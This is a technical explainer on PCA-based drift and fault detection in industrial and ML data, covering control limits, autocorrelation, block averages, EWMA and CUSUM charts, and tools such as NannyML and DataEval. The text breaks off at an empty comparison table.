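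This example is useful for testing code because some published versions of the formula contain misprints. *Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components* (Vanhatalo and Kulahci, 2015) gives the last term in the brackets the wrong sign, which would raise the limit to 1.25. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (Liu and Liu, 2019) prints θ₁² instead of θ₂² in h₀, which would lower the limit to 0.43, and nearly 4% of normal records would exceed it. SAS uses z for 1 − α/2, so setting α = 0.01 gives a 99.5% upper limit.

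*PCA with Efficient Statistical Testing Method for Process Monitoring* (Mu and Venkatasubramanian, 2003) gives a simpler approximation of the limit for Q, which is the average discarded variance multiplied by a chi-squared percentile with one degree of freedom per discarded component. The approximation is exact if all the discarded variances are equal. If they differ widely, the limit is too low and false alarms increase.

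### Limits from held-out data

The alternative is to set each statistic's limit at a high percentile of its values in held-out reference data. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires many records. With 1,000 independent held-out records, only ten lie above the 99th percentile, and the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. *Monitoring multimode processes* uses kernel density estimation, which fits a smooth curve to the values of each statistic, and sets the limit at the value with 99% of the area under the curve to its left. This makes the limit depend less on a few extreme records.

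Running two charts also increases false alarms. At a 1% rate, each chart produces about 88 false alarms a year on hourly data. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* gives each chart half of the intended overall rate, so a total of 1% means a 99.5% limit on each chart.

Requiring several exceedances in a row also reduces false alarms. Vyas and Mercangöz confirm a fault only when at least one statistic stays above its limit for three consecutive samples. This adds little delay for a large fault, but for a fault that puts half of the records over the limit, it raises the average wait for an alarm from 2 records to 14 if the records are independent.

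### Data that are not normal

Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. For instance, if a score follows a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, about 2% of ordinary records exceed the theoretical 99% limit, twice as many as intended. Both the F-distribution limit and the Jackson and Mudholkar limit have this weakness.

Theoretical limits can be less accurate for one statistic than for the other. Vyas and Mercangöz calculated theoretical 99% limits of 42.1 for T² and 4.78 for Q, while the 99th percentiles of their reference data were 67.9 and 5.07. Those data include deliberate disturbances and periods at 70% and 85% of normal throughput, which probably move the retained scores much more than the residuals. That would explain why the T² limit was so much further off.

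Theoretical limits can also be too loose. In the earlier example of a score with two clusters, at −0.9 and 0.9, the 99% limit is about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean in either direction. Fewer than one normal record in 10,000 falls outside that limit, and a fault has to be large to push a record past it. A percentile limit would be tighter.

### Autocorrelated data

Records from a plant usually resemble the ones just before them. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) lists causes of this in chemical processes, including the inertia of large batches and feedback control.

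Vanhatalo and Kulahci measured the effect by simulating two variables, equivalent to the two thermometers, whose random disturbances have a correlation of 0.9. The records are independent in one version, while in the other each variable carries over 0.9 of its previous value. They estimated the components from 500 records and charted the two scores separately, with limits at three standard deviations. When one component is kept, a chart of the first score is equivalent to a T² chart, and a chart of the second is equivalent to a Q chart. The table gives the average number of records before the first alarm.

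| Change, in standard deviations | T², independent | Q, independent | T², autocorrelated | Q, autocorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 386 | 381 | 922 | 785 |
| One variable rises by 1 | 156 | 4.6 | 514 | 34 |
| Both rise by 1 | 43 | 373 | 185 | 778 |
| One rises by 1, the other falls by 1 | 387 | 1.1 | 958 | 10 |

The independent columns confirm that T² and Q detect different kinds of change. When both variables rise together, Q takes about as long to raise an alarm as it does when nothing has changed.

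Autocorrelation lengthens the wait for an alarm in every row. About 0.27% of normal records still fall beyond the limits, but they come in bunches with long gaps between them. Detection also slows down, because if a faulty record falls inside the limits, the next few probably will too.

False alarms become more frequent if the reference data cover too short a period, because autocorrelated readings have not had time to vary over their full range and the estimated variances are too small. Percentile limits have the same problem, and the remedy is a longer reference period. Estimating the covariance from differences between neighbouring records is also a mistake. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart* (Vanhatalo and Kulahci, 2015) reports two simulated cases in which that estimator produced a false alarm every 21 to 46 records, instead of the intended one every 370.

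The same paper compares three ways to handle autocorrelation in a T² chart that uses all the components: ignoring it, resetting the limit by simulation, and charting the errors of a time-series model that forecasts each record from the previous one. In one case, each of two variables depends on the previous values of both. A rise of half a standard deviation in one variable took 24 records to detect when autocorrelation was ignored, 22 with the reset limit, and 10 with the forecast errors. When both variables rose by a full standard deviation, the three methods took 97, 86 and 240 records, in the same order.

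Forecast errors detect lasting shifts badly because the forecast soon includes the shift. If a variable carries over 0.9 of its previous value and jumps by one standard deviation, the first forecast error shifts by 2.3 of its own standard deviations, but later errors shift by only 0.23. A chart of forecast errors is therefore a poor way to detect slow drift. The simulations assume that the analyst knows the true time-series model, so real results would probably be worse.

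### Dynamic PCA

Dynamic PCA adds earlier values to each record. Ku, Storer and Georgakis (1995) introduced it for chemical processes in *Disturbance detection and isolation by dynamic principal component analysis*, and it is still a standard baseline. For example, *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) compares its method with ordinary PCA and with dynamic PCA using a lag of 5 seconds.

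With one lag, each record's row contains the current readings followed by the previous ones. A table with d variables and L lags has d(L + 1) columns. The analyst standardises this wider table, fits the components and calculates T² and Q as before.

The extra columns can reveal relations that differences in response speed hide. In another case from Vanhatalo and Kulahci, the disturbances to two instruments have a correlation of 0.9, but only the slow instrument carries over 0.9 of its previous value. As a result, the readings have a correlation of only 0.39, and the second component's variance is 0.61 instead of 0.1. When the slow instrument's mean rose by one standard deviation, the chart of the second score took 101 records on average to raise an alarm, compared with 4.6 for independent records.

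Adding the slow instrument's previous reading as a third column gives components with variances of 1.98, 1 and 0.02. The component with the smallest variance describes how closely the slow reading follows from its previous value and the fast reading. If the slow instrument suddenly reads one standard deviation too high, the score on this component shifts by 5.2 of its own standard deviations. From the next record on, the previous reading contains the error too, and the shift drops to 0.44. That is less than the shift of 0.91 in the second component when the previous reading isn't included.

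Dynamic PCA is good at detecting sudden jumps, but may not help with a slow drift in a slow instrument. It also needs more reference data because it has more columns. As Vanhatalo and Kulahci point out, its scores are still autocorrelated, so it does not make theoretical limits valid.

### A sensor that drifts slowly

Liu and Liu tested PCA on a central air-conditioning plant in Singapore. They used six measurements taken every minute: the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the chillers, the same two temperatures for the condensers, and the two flow rates. The reference data came from four days in October and four in November.

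For the test, they took 1,032 samples from two other days in November and added a slowly growing error, up to 2.5 °C, to the temperature of the water entering the chillers. They monitored the sum of T² and Q, each divided by its own limit. With ordinary PCA, this index did not stay above its limit until about sample 900, when the error would have reached about 2.2 °C if it grew evenly. The check flagged 111 samples in all.

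The variant used three PCA models, one for each normal state of the plant. Liu and Liu defined the states by the number of chillers and pumps running, the season, and whether people in the building were at work. The check matched each new sample to the closest state and used that state's components and limits. With this variant, the index stayed above its limit from about sample 220, when the error would have been about 0.5 °C if it grew evenly. The check flagged 715 samples.

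Separate models should help in a plant with several normal states, but it is uncertain how much they helped here. Liu and Liu do not report how many alarms either method raised on the same two days without the added error, so tighter limits may account for part of the improvement. Most of the test samples also matched a state whose limit for Q was 0.14, compared with 1.04 and 1.30 for the other two states, which made a small error easier to detect.

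The fault may have made the matching itself less accurate. In another test, with a constant error of about 1 °C, 1,013 of 1,032 samples matched that state, but only 800 did in the drift test. If both tests used the same two days, the growing error probably caused some samples to match the wrong state.

### Why the alarm comes late

Even the better variant needed more than 200 samples, partly because it judged each sample alone. An error has to be large enough to push a single record over the limit, however long it has lasted. For example, suppose one of the thermometers develops a growing error while the other stays correct. The table gives the share of independent records that exceed each 99% limit.

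| Error, in standard deviations | Records over the Q limit | Records over the T² limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 4% |

If the error grows by 0.01 standard deviations a day, it takes 115 days for half of the records to exceed the Q limit, but alarms are already seven times as frequent as normal after 50 days. Someone who dismisses each isolated alarm as chance will miss this increase, so the share of records over the limit is also worth charting.

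Other charts accumulate evidence from one record to the next. MacGregor and Kourti describe a cumulative sum that could use the square root of T², which is called T here. Each new record updates the sum C to

max(0, C + T − a),

where the allowance a is somewhat larger than the normal average of T. In normal operation the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a lasting change that raises the average of T above a, it climbs until it crosses a limit, even if no single record is remarkable. Averaging the reconstruction error over a block of records uses the same principle.

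Mu and Venkatasubramanian ran more elaborate cumulative tests on both the scores and the residuals. In a small simulated process, they shifted the mean of one random input by half a standard deviation at sample 100. Ordinary T² and Q charts did not detect the change effectively, but the cumulative tests raised alarms at samples 132 and 135. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, they changed the temperature of one feed after 36 hours. The ordinary charts again largely failed to detect the change, while the cumulative tests detected it about three hours after it occurred and gave no false alarms during the 36 normal hours before it.

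Autocorrelation is a greater danger for cumulative charts than for single-record ones. Runs of slightly high readings are common in autocorrelated data, and a cumulative chart adds them up as if each were independent evidence. The analyst should therefore set the limit from long stretches of held-out normal data, keeping the records in their original order.

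## Comparing block averages with long-run averages

An analyst can detect smaller shifts by averaging many records and comparing the average with the reference data. Averaging cancels most of the random variation but preserves a lasting shift. In the two-thermometer example, an error of 0.25 standard deviations in one instrument puts only 2% of single records over the Q limit. If the records are independent, the same error moves the average of the second score over 100 records by 5.6 times that average's typical random deviation (its standard error).

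### The calculation

1. Cut the reference data and the new data into blocks of the same length, such as a day or a week, in time order.
2. Compute the scores with the reference means, standard deviations and loadings, and average each score over each block. Do the same for Q.
3. Subtract the long-run average, which is usually the mean of the same quantity over the whole reference period.
4. Divide the difference by the standard error of a block average.
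5. Raise an alarm if the result is above 3 or below −3.

If records are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the average of n records has a standard error of σ/√n. The second thermometer score has a standard deviation of 0.316, so its average over 100 records has a standard error of 0.0316. An error of 0.25 in one thermometer moves that average by 0.25/√2 ≈ 0.18, or 5.6 standard errors.

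The same error raises the average of Q from 0.100 to 0.131, which is only 2.2 standard errors. The increase is small because squaring a small shift makes it even smaller. Averages of the scores are therefore better at detecting a small lasting shift in one direction. The average of Q is useful because it covers all the discarded components at once and also responds to changes in spread.

The long-run average also has error. If it comes from m blocks, the standard error of the difference between a new block's average and the long-run average is √(1 + 1/m) times the standard error of the block average alone, or about 5% larger for ten blocks.

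The procedure is a version of the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. An inspector measures a small group of items at regular intervals, plots the mean of each group, and investigates any mean more than three standard errors from the long-run mean. A second chart tracks the standard deviation within each group. Inspectors usually calculate the limits for the means from the variation within the groups, which works if successive items are independent.

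### What autocorrelation does

Hourly records from a plant are rarely independent. Suppose each has variance σ², and the correlation between records k hours apart is ρᵏ. This is the pattern in a series that carries over a fixed fraction ρ of its previous value. The standard error of a block average then follows in four steps:

1. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A block of n records has n variances, and it has n − k pairs of records that are k hours apart. Each pair counts twice.
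2. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the block average is therefore (σ²/n²) × [n + 2(n − 1)ρ + 2(n − 2)ρ² + … + 2ρⁿ⁻¹].
3. Adding up the series gives (σ²/n) × [(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) − 2ρ(1 − ρⁿ)/(n(1 − ρ)²)].
4. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

For a daily average of hourly data with ρ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the bracketed term in step 3 is 19 − 6.9 = 12.1. The variance is 12.1/24 ≈ 0.50, so the standard error is 0.71. The formula for independent records would give a standard error of 0.20.

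| Block | Standard error if independent | Standard error with ρ = 0.9 | Equivalent number of independent records | Normal blocks outside limits that assume independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.20 | 0.71 | 2 | 39% |
| 7 days | 0.077 | 0.33 | 9 | 48% |
| 30 days | 0.037 | 0.16 | 38 | 49% |

A day of hourly readings contains about as much information on the mean as two independent readings. Longer blocks make the average more precise, but they do not reduce the false alarms caused by assuming that readings are independent. For very long blocks, the true standard error is √19 ≈ 4.4 times the one calculated under that assumption, and about half of all normal blocks trigger an alarm.

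Calculating the limits from the variation within blocks, as on Shewhart's chart, is even worse. Readings from the same day resemble each other, so their standard deviation within a day is typically about 0.72, compared with 1 over a long period. Dividing 0.72 by √24 gives a standard error of 0.15, and limits based on that would exclude 54% of normal days.

### Using the spread between reference blocks

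The formula requires the correlation at every lag, and real series seldom follow the pattern ρᵏ. Suppose half the variance of an hourly score is independent noise and the other half comes from a slow influence, such as the weather, with a correlation of 0.98 from one hour to the next. Consecutive scores then have a correlation of only 0.49. An analyst who assumed the pattern ρᵏ with ρ = 0.49 would get a standard error for the 30-day average that is about a quarter of the correct value.

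A more direct method is to average each reference block and take the standard deviation of those averages. This includes the effect of autocorrelation without having to model it, but it is less reliable for long blocks because a reference period contains few of them. A year has 52 weeks but only 12 months, and a standard deviation estimated from 12 values can easily be 20% too low or too high.

Limits at three standard deviations are therefore too narrow when there are few reference blocks. They would give a false alarm rate of 0.27% if the standard deviation were known exactly. To keep that rate when it is estimated, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of about 3.2 for 50 reference blocks, 4.3 for 10 blocks and 6 for 6 blocks. These multipliers allow for the error in the long-run average and assume that the block averages are independent and roughly normal.

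Very short blocks can break the assumption of independence. If consecutive hourly values have a correlation of 0.9, the averages of neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.26, and the averages of neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.03.

The analyst should plot the reference averages in time order before using their standard deviation to set limits. If the averages rise steadily, the drift increases the standard deviation, and the limits will be too wide to flag a similar drift in the new data.

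### Choosing the long-run average

The long-run average can stay frozen at its value in the reference data, or it can include new data as they arrive. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 standard deviations per block from the first new block onwards. At block 100, the three common choices give very different results:

| Long-run average | Its value at block 100 | Gap to the block average |
|---|---|---|
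| Frozen average of the training data | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cumulative average of all earlier new blocks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the previous ten blocks | 0.945 | 0.055 |

If a block average has a standard error of 0.2, the expected gap from the frozen average reaches three standard errors at block 60. The gap from the cumulative average doesn't reach that size until block 120, because the cumulative average rises half as fast as the score. The gap from the average of the previous ten blocks stays at 0.055 however long the drift continues, so any alarm would be due to chance.

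Comparing each block with an average of recent blocks reveals a sudden jump only briefly. After a jump of one standard deviation, the expected gap between the block and that average is 1.0 in the first block, 0.9 in the second and zero in the eleventh. Someone who looks at the chart a few weeks later may conclude that the problem has gone away, although the score never returned to its old level.

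Some monitoring tools compare new values with recent data by default. Apache Beam, a system for processing data streams, has a detector in its *apache_beam.ml.anomaly.detectors.zscore module* that compares each value with the mean of a sliding window of 1,000 values. A rule in DQOps, a tool for checking data quality, uses a moving average over 30 periods. If the data drifted by 0.01 per period, that average would trail the newest value by only 0.155. These defaults are suited to finding sudden faults in a data pipeline, but not slow drift.

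An average over the whole record, including the block under test, has a different problem. Suppose an analyst compares each year of the gas turbine data with the five-year mean. A year that differs from the other four by 1 differs from the mean by only 0.8, because that year makes up a fifth of the mean. If a score rose steadily from 2011 to 2015, 2013 would look normal and 2011 would look as unusual as 2015. Comparing each year with 2011 would show the steady rise.

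*Environmental Pollution Prediction of NOx by Process Analysis and Predictive Modelling* (Rezazadeh, 2020) does not compare yearly averages with an overall average. The closest it comes is comparing models that predict NOx from the most similar past records. A model that searched all five years had a typical error of 4.4 mg/m³ on test records, while models that searched only the same year had an error of 3.9 mg/m³. This suggests that the relation between the inputs and NOx differed somewhat between years, but it does not show whether the average inputs changed.

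### Block length

Long blocks are better for detecting small lasting shifts, and short blocks are better for detecting brief faults. The table shows the expected change in the block average for a lasting shift of 0.5 standard deviations and for a 12-hour fault that moves the score by 4 standard deviations. The changes are in units of the standard error for hourly data with ρ = 0.9.

| Block | Lasting shift of 0.5 | 12-hour fault of 4 |
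|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 days | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 30 days | 3.1 | 0.4 |

An analyst can chart monthly averages to detect drift and use daily averages or single-record limits to detect brief faults, because no single block length detects both well.

Long blocks also delay the alarm. If the lasting shift begins halfway through a 30-day block, that block's average moves by only half the shift, about 1.5 standard errors. The first good chance of an alarm comes at the end of the next block, 45 days after the shift began.

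Each block should contain a whole number of cycles. If a score rises every afternoon, each 24-hour block contains one afternoon, but a 30-hour block may contain one or two, so its average varies even when the daily pattern stays the same. When weekends differ from weekdays, whole weeks work better than single days, and 28-day blocks work better than calendar months because each has exactly four weekends.

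The number of applications that a loan-scoring model receives may vary a lot from week to week. The average of 100 independent applications has twice the standard error of the average of 400, so each weekly block needs its own limits. Blocks can instead contain equal numbers of records, but they then cover different lengths of time and may no longer contain whole weeks.

### Seasons

Seasonal data need a different long-run average for each part of the year. If a score varies over an annual cycle from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, the peak month's average is about six standard errors above the annual mean, given the 30-day standard error of 0.16. A chart with a single long-run average would raise an alarm every summer and winter.

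The simplest remedy is to compare each month with the same month of earlier years. January's long-run average is then the mean of the reference Januaries. The difficulty is that there are so few of them, and three values are not enough to estimate a standard error. If the spread is similar throughout the year, the analyst can pool the months:

1. Subtract from each monthly average the mean for that calendar month.
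2. Square the results for all months and add them up.
3. Divide by the number of monthly averages minus 12, one for each calendar mean, and take the square root.

Three years of reference data contain 36 monthly averages, so the divisor is 24. This gives a usable estimate that includes the difference between a mild January and a cold one, which hourly data from a single January cannot show. With three reference years, the standard error of the difference between a new January and the reference mean is √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.15 times the pooled value.

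The reference years should stay fixed here too. If each January is compared only with the January before it, the chart shows just one year of drift, however many years the drift lasts.

If there is only one year of reference data and the season affects the scores mainly through the weather, one option is to fit a regression to the reference data, use it to predict each score from air temperature, and then average the prediction errors. This still works in an unusually warm winter if the reference data included similar temperatures.

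### Changes that averages miss

A block average cannot show changes that cancel out within the block. If the second thermometer score is one standard deviation too high in the first half of a block and one too low in the second half, its average does not change, but the average of Q doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, an increase of about seven standard errors for 100 independent records.

A change in spread can also leave the average unchanged. A noisy sensor may be right on average while its individual readings are useless to the model. The analyst should therefore also chart the standard deviation of each score within the block. NannyML's *Summary Statistics* includes the standard deviation, along with the sum, average, median and number of rows. The row count is worth watching because an average may look normal even when half of the records are missing.

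The standard deviation needs its own standard error, which autocorrelation affects less than it affects the standard error of the mean. For normally distributed hourly data with ρ = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1, the 30-day standard deviation has a standard error of about 0.08, three times the value for independent records.

The average of Q is again more useful than the average scores for detecting changes in correlation. In the NannyML "butterfly" data described earlier, the average scores stay the same because each is a weighted sum of the average inputs, which do not change.

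### Several scores at once

An analyst who charts five components every week runs 260 tests a year. With limits at three standard errors, each test has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the analyst can expect about 0.7 false alarms a year, with about a 50% chance of at least one. Limits at two standard errors would produce about 12 a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the limits would need to be at 3.7 standard errors.

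Tests with a looser threshold soon produce many alarms. *Distribution Shift*, from the manual for the Python data-evaluation library DataEval, describes repeated tests on incoming batches. Each test returns a p-value and reports whether it detected drift. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. At a threshold of 0.05, a single weekly test gives on average 2.6 false alarms a year.

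Hotelling's test combines the scores into one test per block. Let g be the list of differences between the block averages and their long-run averages, and let S be the covariance matrix of the block averages. The statistic is

D² = gᵀS⁻¹g.

If the block averages of different scores are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared differences, with each difference measured in standard errors. For the thermometers, an error of 0.25 in one instrument shifts the average of the first score over 100 independent records by 1.28 standard errors and that of the second by 5.59. This gives D² ≈ 1.6 + 31.3 = 32.9, which is above the 99% limit of 9.2 for two scores.

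D² differs from the average of the records' T² values. Averaging T² squares the scores before averaging them, so it loses sensitivity to small lasting shifts, as averaging Q does.

When the data are autocorrelated, the block averages of different scores may be correlated even though the scores are uncorrelated within each record. For example, a disturbance may reach one score an hour before another, a delay that has little effect on daily averages. The analyst should therefore estimate the covariances from the averages of the reference blocks. The T² limit in the previous section then applies, with the number of reference blocks in place of the number of records. For five scores, the 99% limit is 15.1 if the covariances are known exactly, about 19 with 52 reference blocks, and 109 with ten. With ten blocks, separate charts for the individual scores are more practical.

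A single weekly D² test with a 0.27% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about once every seven years. However, D² does not show which score moved, and variation in the other four scores can hide a modest shift in one. A shift of 3.5 standard errors in one score triggers an alarm on that score's own chart but adds only about 12 to D², whose limit for five scores at the 0.27% rate is 18.2.

### EWMA and CUSUM charts

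Comparing each block separately wastes information if several in a row are slightly high. EWMA and CUSUM charts combine successive blocks.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the newest block a weight w and lets the weights of older blocks shrink by a factor of 1 − w each time. If x is a block's deviation from the frozen long-run average, in standard errors, the chart updates its value Z after each block to

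wx + (1 − w)Z,

starting from zero. Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026), in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, give the standard formulas. After b independent blocks, the standard deviation of Z is

√(w/(2 − w) × [1 − (1 − w)²ᵇ]).

(The paper labels this expression the variance.) For w = 0.2, the expression soon settles at 1/3, so the usual three-standard-deviation limits are at −1 and 1. Starting from zero, a single block needs a deviation of about 5 to raise an alarm, but a run of blocks with deviations around 1.5 will also raise one.

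A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for block averages works like the running sum of T described earlier, but with one sum for rises and another for falls. Each block changes them to

max(0, C₊ + x − 0.5) and max(0, C₋ − x − 0.5),

and an alarm occurs when either exceeds 5. If the average rises by one standard error, the first sum grows by about 0.5 per block and reaches 5 after about ten. The last block at which the sum was zero also gives a rough date for the start of the change, which helps in looking for its cause.

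The table gives the average number of independent blocks before an alarm. The EWMA has w = 0.2 and limits at 2.96 times its standard deviation.

| Lasting shift, in standard errors | Each block alone, limits at 3 | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 42 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

EWMA and CUSUM charts detect small shifts about four times as fast as testing each block alone, and they have fewer false alarms. They are slightly slower to detect large shifts. The difference between EWMA and CUSUM is usually too small to matter.

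The false alarm rate has to suit the block length. Louw and colleagues set their limits to give one false alarm in 350 samples on average, to balance keeping operators' trust with detecting real changes. At that rate, each chart of daily averages would give about one false alarm a year, while each chart of weekly averages would give one in nearly seven years.

Autocorrelation is a danger here, as it is for cumulative charts of single records, but averaging over long blocks reduces it. With daily blocks, the remaining correlation of 0.26 still makes the limits in the table too tight, so the analyst should again set them from held-out reference data.

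Louw and colleagues deal with autocorrelation by using the EWMA of earlier values to forecast each new one. Their chart compares the new value with this forecast, with limits that move with the forecast. They argue that the moving limits make the chart more sensitive to gradual drift, but this is doubtful for steady drift because forecast errors detect it badly. If a series rises by d per step, the gap between the newest value and its forecast settles at d/w. For d = 0.01 and w = 0.2, the gap is 0.05, slightly less than the gap from the average of the previous ten blocks. Moving limits make more sense for a series that normally wanders without a fixed mean.

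After each alarm, the improved version ignores further alarms for a fixed number of observations, because a single large shift often triggers several. For model monitoring, grouping these alarms into one event is safer than discarding them, since the later ones may show that the fault is getting worse.

The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM from 1954, is common in software for data streams. INRAE, a French research institute, includes it in *drift detection*, a catalogue of methods for soft sensors. Implementations usually compare each value with the mean of all values so far, so slow drift gradually becomes part of the baseline, as it does with the cumulative average.

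### How NannyML and DataEval set their limits

According to NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection*, the software measures each record's reconstruction error as a distance, the square root of Q. It averages this distance over each block (a "chunk" in NannyML's terminology) and raises an alert if the average is more than three standard deviations from the mean of the reference blocks.

NannyML's *Thresholds* explains that users can change the multiplier, set constant limits or turn off either limit. The lower limit is worth keeping because an unusually small reconstruction error may indicate that a sensor is stuck near its mean.

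An artificial set of car loan applications illustrates the method. The reference data and the new data each have ten blocks of 5,000 applications, and each block covers about a month. The table compares NannyML's reconstruction error results with the block averages of two inputs in NannyML's *Average*.

| | Reconstruction error | Car value | Driver tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert limits | 1.115 to 1.153 | 29,096 to 30,193 | 4.535 to 4.665 |
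| Standard error | 0.007 | 288 | 0.033 |
| New blocks 1 to 5 | 1.131 to 1.145 | 29,232 to 29,984 | 4.512 to 4.651 |
| New blocks 6 to 10 | 1.228 to 1.260 | 48,378 to 49,061 | 4.551 to 4.603 |

In the sixth block, the reconstruction error is 16 standard errors above its long-run average and the average car value is 65 standard errors above its own, so both reveal the change. When a single input changes this much, a chart of that input is more sensitive than a chart of the reconstruction error, and it also shows which input changed.

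The first block for driver tenure, 4.512, raised a false alarm. The ten reference averages happened to lie close together, with a standard deviation of only 0.022, although the standard error is 0.033. With limits based on the standard error, the block would have been inside. Chance produces such a small spread in about one case in eight. With ten independent reference blocks, the actual false alarm rate of these limits is about 2.4% per block, nine times the 0.27% that three standard deviations suggest. (Part of the excess arises because the software divides by the number of blocks, not by one less, when it calculates the standard deviation.)

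The absence of alerts in the reference period does not show that the reference data are clean. In a set of ten values, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean if both are calculated from that set. A bad reference block therefore never raises an alert with the default settings, and it widens the limits for the new data.

NannyML's plots also show a shaded band of three standard errors around each block's value. NannyML's *Calculating Sampling Error* gives the standard error as σ/√n, with σ taken from the reference data. According to the manual, blocks in time order are often not independent, but the result is precise enough. That is reasonable for the artificial loans. For daily averages of hourly data with a correlation of 0.9 between successive hours, the band would be three and a half times too narrow. The alerts do not have this problem because they use the spread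 between reference blocks.

The default of ten blocks can make the limits too narrow or too wide if the reference data and the new data cover different lengths of time. NannyML's *Chunking* warns that the software divides each set into ten, whatever its size. If the reference is a year of hourly data and the new data cover a week, the reference blocks last 36 days and the new ones 17 hours. With a correlation of 0.9, more than half of the new blocks would fall outside the limits even if nothing had changed. If the reference blocks are short and the new ones long, the limits are too wide. Choosing a fixed period or a fixed number of records for each block avoids both errors. The last block is often incomplete and is best dropped, because its average is less precise.

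NannyML's *Chunking Considerations* calls six reference blocks "a reasonable minimum" though far from optimal, and the software issues a warning if there are fewer. Six blocks are very few for limits at three standard deviations, because with that many blocks the t-distribution would put the limits at about six standard deviations.

These descriptions apply to the 0.13 series of the software, which NannyML (2025) released in January 2025 and has since updated to 0.13.1. The data-quality company Soda has bought NannyML. Soda's chief executive, Masschelein, promises in *Soda has acquired ML monitoring startup NannyML* to keep maintaining the open-source library.

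DataEval follows the same procedure, and its code for setting limits derives from NannyML 0.13.0. Its wrapper for block-by-block monitoring calculates a measure of drift for each reference block, sets limits from those values, and compares each new block's value with the limits. Its standard-deviation rule also uses a multiplier of 3 by default. The library also offers rules based on the median or the interquartile range, which are much less sensitive to one bad reference block.

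DataEval's reconstruction check uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and restores its input, rather than PCA. The check averages the reconstruction error over each block. Users can also run a single test on all the new data.

DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* demonstrates monitoring by block on 5,823 images, after adding noise to all but the first 40%. One detector measures how far the new images lie from their nearest neighbours in the reference data. With five blocks, its limits were 17.8 and 18.6. The first two new blocks averaged 18.0 and 18.3, and the other three averaged between 20.1 and 20.3, so the first alarm came in the block where the noise began. That block's first 41 images had no noise, but they barely affected its average. If the noise had started near the end of the block, the average would have moved much less, and the first alarm might have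 come one block later.

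## Using the check on images, text and embeddings, and how it compares with other detectors

A plant may supply a model with 50 sensor readings, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. PCA can run on pixels as it does on sensor readings, but pixel values are a poor way to detect changes in what an image shows. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel changes thousands of values and leaves the content the same. For images and text, analysts therefore usually apply PCA to embeddings, which often have between 384 and 1,024 numbers.

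The embeddings can come from the deployed model itself or from a separate model. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) monitors the deployed model's own embeddings. These are close to what the predictions depend on, but they change whenever someone retrains the model. A separate embedding model avoids that problem, though it may respond to differences that the deployed model ignores.

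### What changes with thousands of dimensions

Components computed from embeddings have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't interpret a loading on the 217th number of an embedding the way they would a loading on discharge pressure. They can instead look at the images or read the texts with the highest and lowest scores on a component.

Two components also hold much less of the variance than the 74% they held for the gas turbine. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, embedded posts from internet newsgroups with MiniLM, a small language model that produces 384 numbers per text. PCA needed 160 components to reach 90% of the variance, although the intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying among the data) was only about 8.

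The two figures are compatible because the data lie on a curved surface and PCA can only fit flat ones. An extreme case is a curve whose coordinates are cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 80θ, sin 80θ. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because θ alone determines each point's position. But if θ is spread evenly over the circle, the 160 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so PCA needs 144 components to capture 90% of the variance.

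A plot of the first two scores is therefore a weak check on embeddings. If the mean of a 384-number embedding shifts in a random direction, the plot typically shows about 7% of the shift's length, or √(2/384). T² and Q matter more here than the plot because together they cover all the directions.

Images and embeddings are simpler to scale than sensor data. Pixels share a unit and the numbers in an embedding usually have similar ranges, so centring without standardising is often enough. This also avoids dividing by zero for pixels that never vary, such as those at the black edges of scanned digits. The reference set has to be large, because the shrinkage of new scores described earlier gets worse as the number of variables approaches the number of records.

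### A comparison on images

The best-known comparison of PCA with other detectors on images is by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. It uses two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, 3,072 values). The procedure was as follows:

1. Fit PCA to the training images and keep 32 components, which hold about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10.
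2. Alter the test images. Some alterations added noise, rotated, moved or enlarged the images, or removed images of one class. Others made adversarial changes, small alterations designed to mislead a classifier. Most came in three strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.
3. Compute the scores of between 10 and 10,000 altered test images, and of unaltered validation images that played no part in the fitting.
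4. Compare the two sets of scores, component by component, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Report a shift if any p-value is below 0.05/32.

Rabanser and colleagues ran the same tests on other representations of the images. One was the set of ten class probabilities from a neural network trained to classify the images. Another came from an untrained autoencoder, which uses random weights to compress the images. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

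| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
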